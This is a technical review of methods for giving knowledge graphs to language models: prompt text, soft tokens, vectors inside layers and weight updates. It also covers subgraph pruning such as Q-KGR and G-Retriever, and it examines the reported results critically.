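# Injecting knowledge-graph representations into language models: methods, gains and internal effects

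## How a knowledge graph can be given to a language model

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (bank, is a, institution). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so the triples form a network in which things are nodes and relations are labelled edges. A language model's knowledge is instead spread across many numerical weights, which are adjusted by training on text. Facts in the weights are hard to find and correct, and many facts are missing from them. A graph is easy to inspect and update but cannot interpret a question, so researchers are interested in combining it with a language model.

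One way to give a knowledge graph to a language model is to write the relevant triples as text in the prompt. The other is to encode the graph as vectors, the lists of numbers the model computes with internally, and insert these at the model's input, in its layers or in its weights.

### A riddle and its subgraph

*Question-guided Knowledge Graph Re-scoring and Injection for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a riddle to introduce Knowformer, a method that adds graph vectors to a model's feed-forward layers. The riddle is "This is the most famous bank where children keep their assets", and the options are repository, bank vault, piggybank (the answer) and pig. The riddle comes from *RiddleSense* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a set of 5,715 multiple-choice riddles collected from public websites. Riddles in the dataset have five options, but the paper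 prints only four for this one. The facts come from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday words and phrases assembled from expert resources, crowd-sourcing and games (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*).

ConceptNet is far too large to use whole. The copy used in *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) has 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million edges, nearly all of them irrelevant to a question about piggybanks. So a program first retrieves a subgraph. It matches the words of the question and the options to nodes, called "topic entities", and then keeps every node that lies on a path of up to k edges between two of them. This is called k-hop retrieval, because each step along an edge is a hop. For open questions, which have no options, *The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) starts from the entities in the question alone and expands outward, first following the relations closest to those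 the question mentions.

A larger k captures more of the relevant paths, but the subgraph grows quickly. Lin and colleagues measured the shortest ConceptNet paths between the concepts in each riddle and its answer, and found that 4.6% were one hop long, 31.6% two hops and 47.8% three, so a limit of two hops would miss most of them. Yasunaga and colleagues found that three hops brought in more than 400 nodes on average, and they used two hops, keeping the 200 nodes that a language model scored as most relevant.

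Much of the retrieved subgraph is misleading. For the riddle, the paths bank → river bank → human → repository and bank → robber → repository both connect the question to a wrong answer. Such paths are likely in RiddleSense because Lin and colleagues drew candidate wrong options from ConceptNet, choosing concepts within two hops of the right answer and one hop of the question's concepts. A connection in the graph is thus weak evidence that an option is correct, and Zhang and colleagues add a component called Q-KGR that scores each edge against the question to suppress irrelevant paths.

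### Turning the subgraph into vectors

The usual encoder is a graph neural network (GNN). Each node starts with a vector, typically one that a language model has computed from the node's name. In each layer of the network, every node then receives "messages" from its neighbours and uses them to update its own vector. Yasunaga and colleagues use the following update, which Zhang and colleagues adapt:

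h′(t) = f( Σ α(s,t) · m(s,t) ) + h(t)

Here h(t) is the current vector of node t and h′(t) is the new one. The sum runs over the neighbours s of t, and over t itself. The message m(s,t) depends on the vector of s and on the relation between the two nodes, so otherwise similar "is a" and "located at" edges can carry different information. The small trained network f transforms the sum, and h(t) is added to the result.

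The weights α(s,t) make this a form of graph attention, which *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A trained function scores how important each neighbour is to t, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The vector for piggybank can then depend heavily on one neighbour and very little on another. Each layer moves information by one hop, so in a three-layer network a node can be influenced by nodes up to three hops away. To get a single vector for the whole subgraph, one can average the node vectors, or add an extra node joined to all the topic entities and use its vector.

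Stacking more layers lets each node receive information from more distant nodes, but it also makes the nodes' vectors more alike. Each layer blends a node with its neighbours, so nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods get similar blends, and with enough repetition the vectors drift towards a common value. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) compares this to dollops of paint that a brush mixes into one colour. In the riddle, piggybank and repository would become hard to tell apart. Attention weights do not prevent this. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such networks lose expressive power exponentially as depth increases.

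Researchers disagree about how much this smoothing matters in practice. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) attributes much of the damage to vectors shrinking to zero, an old problem in deep networks, and reports that standard remedies such as normalisation and adding back the old vector still work. The update above already adds back the old vector. Zhang and colleagues recommend about five layers and blame smoothing for the limit, but their evidence is the accuracy at different depths, which does not isolate the cause.

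### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) called this design the transformer.

The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. Three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, and returns a weighted sum of their values, with more weight where query and key match well:

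Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the keys. This is how the vector at "assets" can take in the fact that the sentence also mentions a bank and children. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in.

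The feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what they do. Without its constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ) · V

which looks very much like attention. Each row of K acts as a key and the corresponding row of V as its value. The difference is that these keys and values are fixed weights, whereas attention computes its own from the prompt. On this view the layer is a memory: the token's vector x matches some keys, and the layer returns the sum of their values in proportion to the match.

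To test the idea, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the top layer, for example, responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value ranked highest matched the word that followed its key's strongest example in only up to 3.5% of cases, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

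If rows of K and V work as memories, one could add a fact by appending a row to each. The new key would match text about children's savings, and the new value would push the output towards "piggybank". Zhang and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues as grounds for a method of this kind. But Geva and colleagues' experiments do not show that a model keeps one fact per row. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top word was one that no single memory ranked first. The output of an appended pair is added to that of many other memories, so its effect on the answer has to be measured.

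One can also alter the existing matrices. Retraining all of them is expensive, and the common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains an addition to it, so that the layer uses

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Afterwards one can add BA into W permanently, and the model runs exactly as fast as before.

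### Four places of entry

Surveys group these methods in slightly different ways. *Graph2text or Graph2token* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that turn graphs into readable text from those that turn them into token vectors. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third group, which merges graph processing into the model's layers. A fourth comes from work on storing documents in weights.

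**Text in the prompt.** The program writes the subgraph out in words, and the model processes it like any other text. *GNN-RAG* (2024), for instance, lists paths through the graph in the prompt, with an instruction to answer based on them. For the riddle, the list might well include the robber.

**Soft tokens at the input.** A soft token is a vector placed among the word vectors that corresponds to no word. A graph neural network encodes the subgraph, and a small trained network called a projector converts the result to the dimensions the language model uses. G-Retriever is a well-known example. In Pirrò's more recent design, the frozen model receives one vector for the whole subgraph, then vectors for the most relevant nodes, then the question.

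**Vectors inside the layers.** These methods add vectors to the model's layers and leave its input unchanged. *KBLaM* (2024) turns each triple into a key and a value for every attention layer, so the question's tokens can attend to the triple as if it were another token. Knowformer adds its extra key-value pair to the feed-forward layer.

Training **updates the model's weights** so that it can answer without being shown the facts. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a separate LoRA for each document and loads the relevant ones instead of the text. A hypernetwork, which outputs another network's weights, could produce such an update without another round of training.

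| Place of entry | What needs training | Cost in prompt length | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Nothing in the language model; sometimes the retriever | Several tokens per triple | None |
| Soft tokens | GNN and projector; sometimes a LoRA | From one position to one per selected node | Needed for training, even if the model stays frozen |
| Vectors inside the layers | Encoder and projectors; often a LoRA | None | Needed, along with changes to the layers' code |
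| Weight updates | The weights, a LoRA, or a hypernetwork | None | Needed |

The last column matters greatly in practice because, as Wang and colleagues point out, text is the only one of their three routes that works directly with closed models, which users can reach only through a company's interface. Freezing the model does not remove this restriction, because training the projector still requires passing error signals back through the model's weights. Text also reaches the model's input limit first, since a single node or edge may need a whole sentence. An encoder can compress thousands of nodes into one vector, but the compression may lose facts.

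### Computed for the question or stored in the weights

The word "parameters" causes confusion in this literature. Zhang and colleagues describe Knowformer as injecting knowledge into the model's "parameter space". This is partly fair, since the extra key and value sit beside rows of the weight matrices and multiply the token's vector as those rows do. But the GNN computes them anew from the subgraph retrieved for each question, and the model need not keep them afterwards, so the injection is question-dependent. In stored injection, training writes the facts into weights that persist between questions. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2025) reserves the term "parametric" for knowledge that enters through such parameter updates.

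If ConceptNet were deleted after training, a question-dependent method would lose its source of facts, but a stored one would keep working. A question-dependent method can also use a corrected triple on the next question, whereas a stored one needs another update first.

Storing text in a model's weights also gives lower accuracy than putting it in the prompt. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) gave the same 8-billion-parameter model the same documents in several ways. The model averaged 73.6 across five benchmarks with the right document in the prompt, 64.5 with the document trained into a LoRA, and 24.9 with no document, so the weights did take up much of the content. But on a set of technical-support questions, averaging the LoRAs of three retrieved documents instead of using one cut the score from 57.4 to 23.5. These results are for documents,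 and graphs may behave differently.

Where the graph information enters the model does not determine which kind a method is. A hypernetwork that generates a new weight update for each question and then discards it is question-dependent, even though it changes weights. *KBLaM* falls between the two kinds because its vectors depend only on the triples and can be computed in advance, but are stored separately from the model. Question-dependent methods often train a LoRA at the same time, on thousands of questions with their answers, and this LoRA persists across questions. It can learn the test's format or some of the facts behind it, which can raise the score even if the graph vectors contribute nothing.

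## Removing irrelevant paths from the retrieved subgraph

The two paths in the riddle about the bank are misleading for different reasons. Each step in bank → robber → repository is reasonable enough, since robbers go to banks and a repository holds things worth stealing, but the whole chain has nothing to do with where children keep their savings. The path bank → river bank → human → repository confuses two meanings of "bank" and then passes through "human", a node so general that it lies within a few steps of almost every other node.

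Multiple-choice questions add to the problem of irrelevant paths because the program searches for paths to every option. When only one of four or five options is right, most of the paths it finds may well lead to wrong answers.

### Choosing nodes or a connected tree

The simplest remedy is to score each node's relevance to the question. Yasunaga and colleagues append the node's name to the question and one of its answer options, then use a language model to compute how probable the name is in that context. They use this score to choose which 200 nodes to keep and as an extra input when the graph neural network computes its attention weights. On the development questions of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, adding the score raised accuracy from 75.56% to 76.54%. The benefit was larger where the retrieved graph was larger. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.5% on test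 questions with more than ten topic entities, which brought in 160 nodes on average, and from 72.8% to 73.4% on the rest, which brought in 90.

Node scoring gives "robber" the same score on every path. In a riddle about a bank, "robber" may be a fairly probable word, and "repository" is one of the options, so filtering by node score could easily keep both.

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, select a connected piece of the graph instead of separate nodes. They use one sentence encoder to turn the question and the text of every node and edge into vectors, and find the k nodes and k edges that lie closest to the question. These receive prizes, from k for the best match down to 1, and everything else gets zero. An algorithm then looks for the connected subgraph with the largest value of

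(prizes of its nodes) + (prizes of its edges) − C × (number of edges)

where C is a fixed cost per edge. Computer scientists call this the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem.

He and colleagues set C, the cost per edge, to 0.5 for WebQSP, a set of 4,737 questions about facts in the knowledge graph Freebase. Suppose a node with a prize of 2 lies three edges away from the rest of the subgraph, and nothing on the way has a prize. Including it costs 1.5, so the algorithm keeps it, along with the nodes that connect it, which would rank poorly on their own. At five edges the cost would be 2.5, and the algorithm would leave the node out. The standard algorithm allows prizes only on nodes, so He and colleagues subtract an edge's prize from its cost. If the prize is larger than the cost, they replace the edge with an extra node whose prize is the difference.

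This retrieval shrinks the average WebQSP graph from 1,371 nodes to 18, and its text from 100,627 tokens to 610. He et al. used a frozen Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and measured how often its first answer was right. Their full method scored 70.49% with this retrieval and 63.84% without it. With text input only and no training, the same model scored 41.06% when the prompt included the unpruned graph and 61.16% when it contained only the question.

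These comparisons probably overstate the harm of irrelevant facts, so they may not show that irrelevant facts are worse than no facts. He and colleagues capped the text at 512 tokens, so the model would have received only about the first 0.5% of an unpruned graph, and often not the part with the answer. The effect of k is also unclear. The score was 69.77% with k at 3, 72.48% at 10 and 70.39% at 20. He and colleagues attribute the lower scores to missing facts when k is small and distraction when it is large. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, reproduced the method and found that re-evaluating the same weights moved the WebQSP score by about one point. They also found that the graph influences the answers mainly through the text in the prompt, so G-Retriever's results are mostly evidence about pruning text.

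The minimum-cost tree can be the wrong one. *AGRAG* (2025) gives a medical example in which this tree consists of two facts, one linking the kidney to kidney cancer and the other linking it to tumours, and the model would probably give the wrong answer "tumors". The connecting paths are chosen because they are short, regardless of their content. He and colleagues list the untrained retrieval as a limitation. Later systems tend to keep the tree but use it as a starting point. *Align-GRAG* (2025) describes its result as a preliminary subgraph, and *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses it as preprocessing before a trained retriever makes the final selection.

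### Choosing whole paths

*KnowGPT* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to learn which paths to extract. A program starts at an entity in the question, picks one edge after another, and gets a reward if the path reaches its target within a limited number of steps. This favours short paths, but a path that reaches the target by luck gets the same reward as a sensible one. For example, bank → robber → piggybank would count as a success if it were in the graph.

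*Explore-on-Graph* (2026), in which the language model itself explores the graph, adds a second reward for this reason. It first searches for paths between the question's entities and the known answer, and asks a language model whether each one fits what the question means. Only the approved paths serve as references. The reward for a new attempt is then

R = R(outcome) + α · R(path)

where R(path) is the share of triples in the reference path that the attempt reproduces, and α sets how much this matters. The quality of the reward therefore depends on the language model's judgement of the reference paths.

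*GNN-RAG* uses a graph neural network to classify every node in a large subgraph as an answer or not, then keeps the shortest paths from the question's entities to the highest-scoring nodes. On two-hop WebQSP questions, the paths from a three-layer network included a right answer 88.5% of the time and took up a median of 357 tokens, compared with 79.8% and 2,582 tokens for a one-layer network. A language model fine-tuned to propose sequences of relations did worse than the three-layer network on these questions (82.1%). It did better on one-hop questions, with 87.1% against 82.4% for the graph neural network, because matching the question's wording to the right relation matters more there than searching deeply.

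Combining the two retrievers raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers, from 71.3 to 73.5. Adding paths from a second graph neural network then lowered it to 72.3, perhaps because the model handled the longer input less well. The drop is small, but it also occurs on a harder set of questions.

The method's weak point is the first step. If the network ranks repository highly, the program will supply the misleading path bank → robber → repository as support, because that path is only two hops long. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) builds a separate subgraph for each answer a language model proposes, using the shortest paths between that answer and the question's entities. The misleading path remains, but only in the subgraph for repository, which a reranker can compare with the subgraph for piggybank.

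All these methods assume that the facts in the graph are true. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, 2025) points out that real graphs also contain erroneous and conflicting triples. A false triple that closely matches the question would pass any of these filters.

### How Q-KGR scores edges

Q-KGR, the re-scorer that Zhang and colleagues built for Knowformer, keeps the whole retrieved subgraph and weights each edge. They reason that an edge holds more information than a node because it includes a subject, a relation and an object, so its score can reflect how two concepts interact.

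The program first runs the subject and object of each edge through a pre-trained language model, which returns the vectors e(s) and e(o). The same model encodes the question, and the program averages the vectors of the entities in it to get e(q). Zhang and colleagues freeze this encoder, since a subgraph has many edges and training the encoder on all of them would be expensive. The score is then

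η = Normalize( Bilinear( [e(s), e(o)], e(q) ) )

The bilinear layer multiplies each number in the pair's vector by each number in the question's vector and by a trained weight for that combination, then adds up the results. It does this once for "relevant" and once for "irrelevant".

The normalisation step comes in two versions. The soft one, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the two totals and converts them into two positive numbers that sum to one. The number for "relevant" becomes the edge's score. The noise makes the system try out different weightings during training. In the hard version each edge is simply in or out, with a score of 1 or 0. This causes a problem for training, which needs to know how a small change in the score would affect the answer, and a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. Zhang and colleagues get around it with a "straight-through" gradient:

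η ← η + one_hot(η) − sg(η)

Here one_hot sets the larger of the two numbers to 1 and the other to 0, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a value that training treats as a constant. If the soft score is 0.9, the result is 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 = 1, so the network uses a hard 1. When the error signal travels back, the last two terms are constants, so it reaches the scorer as though the network had used 0.9.

No labels show which ConceptNet edges matter to a riddle, so the scorer is trained jointly with the rest of the system, using only the loss on the final answer. Training adjusts its weights to produce scores that make the right option more probable, so the edges it scores highly may not be the ones a person would call relevant.

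The published scoring equation omits the relation label, which weakens the argument for scoring edges. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as comparing the question with each triple, but the encoder receives only the subject and the object, so a "synonym" edge and an "antonym" edge between the same two nodes would get the same score. The ordinary attention weights do use the relation, so the network can learn that some relations are generally more useful than others. But those weights don't take the question into account, so the network has no direct way to learn that "located at" matters for one question and "is a" for another.

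Other methods do use the relation. In *GNN-RAG*, the strength of each message depends on how well its relation matches the question. *CE-GOCD* (2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, compares the full triple with the question's keywords, multiplies the result by a weight for the type of relation, and deletes edges below a threshold that varies with the size of the subgraph. Ao, Yu and colleagues (2025) rely on relations most in *LightPROF*. They predict how many hops the question needs, collect every sequence of relations up to that length, and have a language model rank the sequences against the question before considering particular entities. They argue that entities change constantly while relations are fairly stable.

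### What happens to the messages

Q-KGR multiplies each attention weight by the edge's score:

α(s,t) = η · exp(γ(s,t)) / Σ exp(γ(s′,t))

where γ(s,t) is the raw attention score for the message from s to t. The sum below the line contains no η, so the new weights no longer add up to one.

Suppose piggybank has three incoming edges with equal attention of 1/3, and the re-scorer gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. (The node's message to itself is left out to keep the numbers simple.)

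| Edge | Attention | Score η | Weight in Q-KGR | Weight if rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Third | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The first edge supplies three quarters of the message in both cases. But Q-KGR reduces the message's total weight to 40% of what it was, so the node's old vector, which the network adds back afterwards, will tend to have more influence.

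Not rescaling the weights may be an advantage. If all three edges scored 0.1, rescaling would restore each weight to 1/3 and cancel the re-scorer's effect. Without rescaling, the total falls to 0.1, and a node with only irrelevant neighbours stays close to what it was. However, a useful message also becomes weak when it arrives among many others. If a node has thirty equally weighted edges, one scoring 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the good edge contributes 0.03 and the other 29 contribute about 0.10 in total. Rescaling would not help, because it leaves these proportions unchanged, but hard labels would, because they set the bad edges to zero.

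### What re-scoring adds to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared the options on RiddleSense and on ARC, a set of school science exam questions. They used the language model FLAN-T5 in two sizes, XL (3 billion parameters) and XXL (11 billion), and kept the rest of the system the same. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model and question set | No scores | Node scores | Edge scores, soft | Edge scores, hard |
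|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, RiddleSense development | 72.99 | 72.73 | 74.67 | 73.91 |
| XL, RiddleSense test | 73.73 | 74.31 | 78.43 | 71.57 |
| XL, ARC development | 77.26 | 77.26 | 77.59 | 76.59 |
| XL, ARC test | 72.61 | 72.55 | 73.38 | 73.81 |
| XXL, RiddleSense development | 78.82 | 78.72 | 79.84 | 80.82 |
| XXL, RiddleSense test | 79.61 | 79.31 | 80.98 | 82.16 |
| XXL, ARC development | 79.60 | 80.27 | 80.27 | 79.60 |
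| XXL, ARC test | 78.50 | 78.10 | 79.78 | 78.75 |

Soft edge scores beat no scores in all eight rows, by 1.5 points on average. Node scores make almost no difference, adding 0.02 points on average. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also found node scores weak or redundant, though Yasunaga and colleagues measured a benefit in their own system. Hard labels beat soft ones in three of the eight rows. On the RiddleSense test set, hard labels give the best result with the larger model but the worst with the smaller one, so it seems far from settled whether hard or soft labels are better.

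The largest gain, 4.7 points on the RiddleSense test set with the smaller model, is an outlier, since the other seven gains average about one point. The test set is half of the original development set, and the two scores correspond to 376 and 400 correct answers out of 510. Sampling error alone is nearly two points on each score. It would be unwise to expect a gain this large elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the node scores in Yasunaga and colleagues' system with their own edge scores. Accuracy rose from 67.80% to 68.56% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 73.41% to 75.02% on CommonsenseQA, and from 38.0% to 38.49% on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The gain on CommonsenseQA is more convincing than the one on OpenBookQA, which is well within the run-to-run variation that Yasunaga and colleagues reported for that set (a standard deviation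 of 2.75 points).

### The noise test

To test how well the re-scorer works on noisy subgraphs, Zhang and colleagues limited each subgraph to 200 nodes, replaced a share of these with distractors that lie on no one-hop path between topic entities, and connected the distractors to the topic entities by hand. They label the results table OpenBookQA, but the text refers to RiddleSense, and the scores without distractors exactly match those for the RiddleSense test set.

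| Share of distractor nodes | XL, no scores | XL, edge scores | XXL, no scores | XXL, edge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.73 | 78.43 | 79.61 | 80.98 |
| 10% | 73.30 | 78.44 | 79.53 | 80.93 |
| 20% | 72.86 | 78.30 | 78.70 | 80.56 |
| 30% | 71.53 | 78.14 | 76.01 | 79.63 |
| 40% | 69.25 | 77.54 | 74.31 | 78.52 |
| 50% | 65.45 | 76.28 | 72.27 | 77.89 |

With half the nodes replaced with distractors, the smaller model loses 8.3 points without re-scoring and 2.2 points with it. The same model trained with LoRA and given no graph scores 72.94%. Injecting the original subgraph without re-scoring beats this by less than a point. That advantage is gone at 20% distractors, and at 50% the model does 7.5 points worse than with no graph. The larger model reaches 74.90% with LoRA alone, and injection without re-scoring falls below that at 40% distractors. So injecting an unpruned graph can lower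 performance if the graph is noisy enough.

Each distractor replaces a node that may have been useful, so the test adds noise and may also remove useful information. But the re-scored system lost the same share of its nodes and dropped only about two points, so the noise probably caused most of the unscored system's drop.

The same result may also mean that the model doesn't depend much on which facts the graph contains, since removing half the retrieved nodes lowers the score by only two points. Injecting random facts would test this more directly. The distractors are probably also easier to recognise than the misleading paths that motivated the method. A node with no close connection to the riddle should differ clearly from it in meaning, whereas "robber" and "river bank" are both obviously linked to "bank".

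Zhang and colleagues also looked for natural noise. No one has labeled which retrieved paths are irrelevant, so they counted the prepositional phrases in each riddle, assuming that phrases such as "in the dark" bring in more paths. Re-scoring helped only a little on riddles with at most one such phrase, and clearly more on riddles with two or more.

The number of prepositional phrases in a riddle is a poor proxy for noise in its subgraph. A prepositional phrase can just as well supply the clue that leads to the answer, and riddles with more of them are presumably longer and harder in other ways. The groups are also small. Splitting about 510 riddles into five groups leaves around 100 in each, so the standard error of each accuracy is around four points. The riddles could easily have been grouped by their number of topic entities or retrieved edges instead, as Yasunaga and colleagues did when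 they separated questions with more than ten entities from the rest. However, those counts also measure the subgraph's size and only indirectly its noise.

In one example, a riddle about an ancient invention that lets people see through walls, the scorer gave high scores to edges joining "window" to words such as "see" and "transparent". It gave low scores to edges around "kaleidoscope", the answer the system chose without re-scoring. This is the intended behaviour, but one selected example doesn't show how often it occurs.

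### Irrelevant facts or a missing answer

Recent work on graphs in the prompt suggests that irrelevant facts matter less than these results imply. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) used 125 questions with known answer paths in Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including the answer path, and Canedo replaced the other triples in steps with triples from a different question's subgraph.

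When all the triples outside the answer path were replaced, the F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The result was much the same for questions the models could not answer without the graph. Replacing the whole subgraph, including the answer path, cut the score from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Prompts with up to 200 triples did not perform measurably worse than those with the answer path alone. Canedo concludes that effort should go into finding the answer path, and sees no evidence that pruning like that in *GNN-RAG* improves accuracy, although it may save tokens.

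The result has limits. The answer path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so irrelevant material never made up much more than half of the prompt, whereas a k-hop subgraph may consist almost entirely of it. The irrelevant triples were also about an unrelated topic, which makes them easier to ignore than triples closely related to the question. Canedo also built the subgraphs from known correct queries, without a retriever. But the experiment separates the effect of noise from the effect of losing the answer, which neither the G-Retriever comparison nor the noise test of Zhang and colleagues does.

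The main danger of pruning is that a filter may delete the answer. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) notes that a small subgraph may exclude the right answer, while a large one may bring in too much noise. It therefore grows the subgraph one node at a time, using a language model to judge each candidate against the question and the current subgraph. In *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026), the language model keeps a store of useful triples and searches the graph again whenever a new sub-question arises, so it can still find a triple that it passed over earlier. Q-KGR's soft scores also reduce the risk, since an edge with a low score still contributes a little, but they cannot recover anything that the original k-hop retrieval missed.

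Noise may well do more harm in vectors than in text. In a prompt, each triple has its own tokens, and attention can give the irrelevant ones little weight. Knowformer instead supplies a single graph vector to each layer it modifies. The graph neural network has already mixed robber and piggybank into that vector, and the language model has no obvious way to separate them. This could explain why Canedo found no harm from noise while Zhang and colleagues found a lot. But the two studies also used very different models, questions and kinds of noise, so this explanation is a guess.

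## Graph encodings placed at the input as soft tokens

A soft token is a graph vector placed at the input, where the model processes it like a word. This is simpler than Knowformer's method, which puts the vector inside the model's layers. But training adjusts the vector to make the right answers more probable, which doesn't necessarily require it to encode information about the graph.

### How G-Retriever builds its token

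G-Retriever starts from the small subgraph that its Steiner-tree retrieval returns. The sentence vectors of the nodes and edges, each 1,024 numbers long, go into a four-layer GNN, which updates the node vectors. He and colleagues average these into one vector h for the whole subgraph. A projector then converts h into a vector t of 4,096 numbers, the size of a word vector in Llama 2:

t = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

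The W's and b's are trained weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector t is the graph token. It comes first in the input, followed by the verbalised graph and then the question.

The language model stays frozen, and the loss on the answer updates only the projector and the GNN, about 31 million weights in total. The GNN does not take the question as input, so the question affects the token only through the choice of subgraph.

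The model therefore gets the same subgraph twice, as a vector and as text. He et al. added the text partly because the token alone conveyed little detail. In one example, a model given only a graph token answered that the animal in the bushes was a deer, but the graph contained an elephant. They also checked 100 responses in which the models had to list supporting nodes and edges. In the token-only model's responses, 31% of the listed nodes and 12% of the listed edges were in the graph, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever.

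He et al. also retrained the system without some of its parts. On WebQSP, the set of questions about Freebase, the score fell from 70.49% to 54.62% without the graph encoder and to 56.96% without the verbalised graph. They concluded that the two forms of the graph complement each other. However, 56.96% is lower than the 61.16% that the same language model scored with no training and no graph, so the token seems to be a poor substitute for the text.

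### Variants with other tokens

Tian, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, had already designed a graph token for multiple-choice questions. Their method, GNP, puts the token in front of the question and options and leaves out the verbalised graph. After a GNN has encoded the two-hop subgraph, an attention step relates the nodes to the text:

H₃ = softmax(H₂ · Tᵀ / √d) · T

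Here H₂ holds the node vectors and T the word vectors of the input text, converted to the same size. The nodes serve only as queries and the words supply both the keys and the values, although Tian and colleagues describe this step as a way to find the nodes most relevant to the question. In the riddle about the bank, the new vector for "piggybank" would be a weighted average of the riddle's word vectors, and the graph would affect only the weights. The published equation has no term that adds the old node vector back. The program then averages the new vectors and passes the result through a projector.

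GNP adds a second training loss, for link prediction, which hides some edges of the subgraph and trains the system to score them above random false edges. This trains the GNN to encode the graph whether or not doing so helps with the answer. Removing this loss lowered accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA by 1.0 points with the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model and by 3.6 points with the 11-billion-parameter one. Tian and colleagues also tried a GNN that models relation types, but it did not raise the score on any of four question sets with either model. This is odd if the token helps by carrying facts from the graph, because those facts are incomplete without their relations.

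A single vector may be too small to represent a whole subgraph, and one vector per node becomes impractical when there are many nodes. *Query-Aware Learnable Graph Pooling Tokens as Prompt for Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a fixed number of trained tokens. Each token is connected to every node and collects information by message passing. In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning* (2026), the language model requests fixed-size blocks of graph tokens while it generates its answer, so the blocks it reads later can depend on the earlier ones.

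Pirrò's GRALAN combines a graph vector with several node vectors. Its GNN has a separate weight matrix for each type of relation. Like GNP, it uses attention to relate the nodes to the question, but it then adds each node's earlier vector back, which can preserve information about the node itself. Trained markers separate the graph vector, the node vectors and the question, and the input doesn't include a verbalised graph.

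In GRALAN, a trained classifier picks the answer from the entities in the subgraph instead of having the frozen language model write it. The classifier's input is the model's internal vector at a final answer marker. It chooses only from the subgraph, so the answer is always a real entity but cannot be right if retrieval missed the correct one. Because the classifier learns from questions with known answers, a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the language model made much use of the node vectors.

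### Nearly the same token for every graph

When a model receives the graph both as a token and as text, its score doesn't indicate which one it used, so Di Francesco and colleagues examined G-Retriever's tokens directly. They used the three benchmarks from the original work: WebQSP, ExplaGraphs and SceneGraphs. In ExplaGraphs, the model uses a graph of about five nodes to judge whether one argument supports or counters another. SceneGraphs contains questions about the objects in an image. They also tested two simpler graph encoders (GAT and GCN), a second language model (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters), and a version of Llama 2 with a LoRA.

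They compared tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The figures below are averages over pairs of test questions.

| Benchmark | Version of G-Retriever | Score (%) | Cosine before the projector | Cosine of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | Default | 85.56 | 0.678 | 0.997 |
| ExplaGraphs | GAT encoder | 85.20 | 0.457 | 0.998 |
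| ExplaGraphs | GCN encoder | 78.88 | 0.423 | 0.985 |
| SceneGraphs | Default | 81.35 | 0.630 | 0.993 |
| SceneGraphs | GAT encoder | 80.20 | 0.693 | 0.998 |
| SceneGraphs | GCN encoder | 80.55 | 0.428 | 0.998 |
| WebQSP | Default | 70.33 | 0.593 | 0.996 |
| WebQSP | With LoRA | 74.32 | 0.621 | 0.997 |
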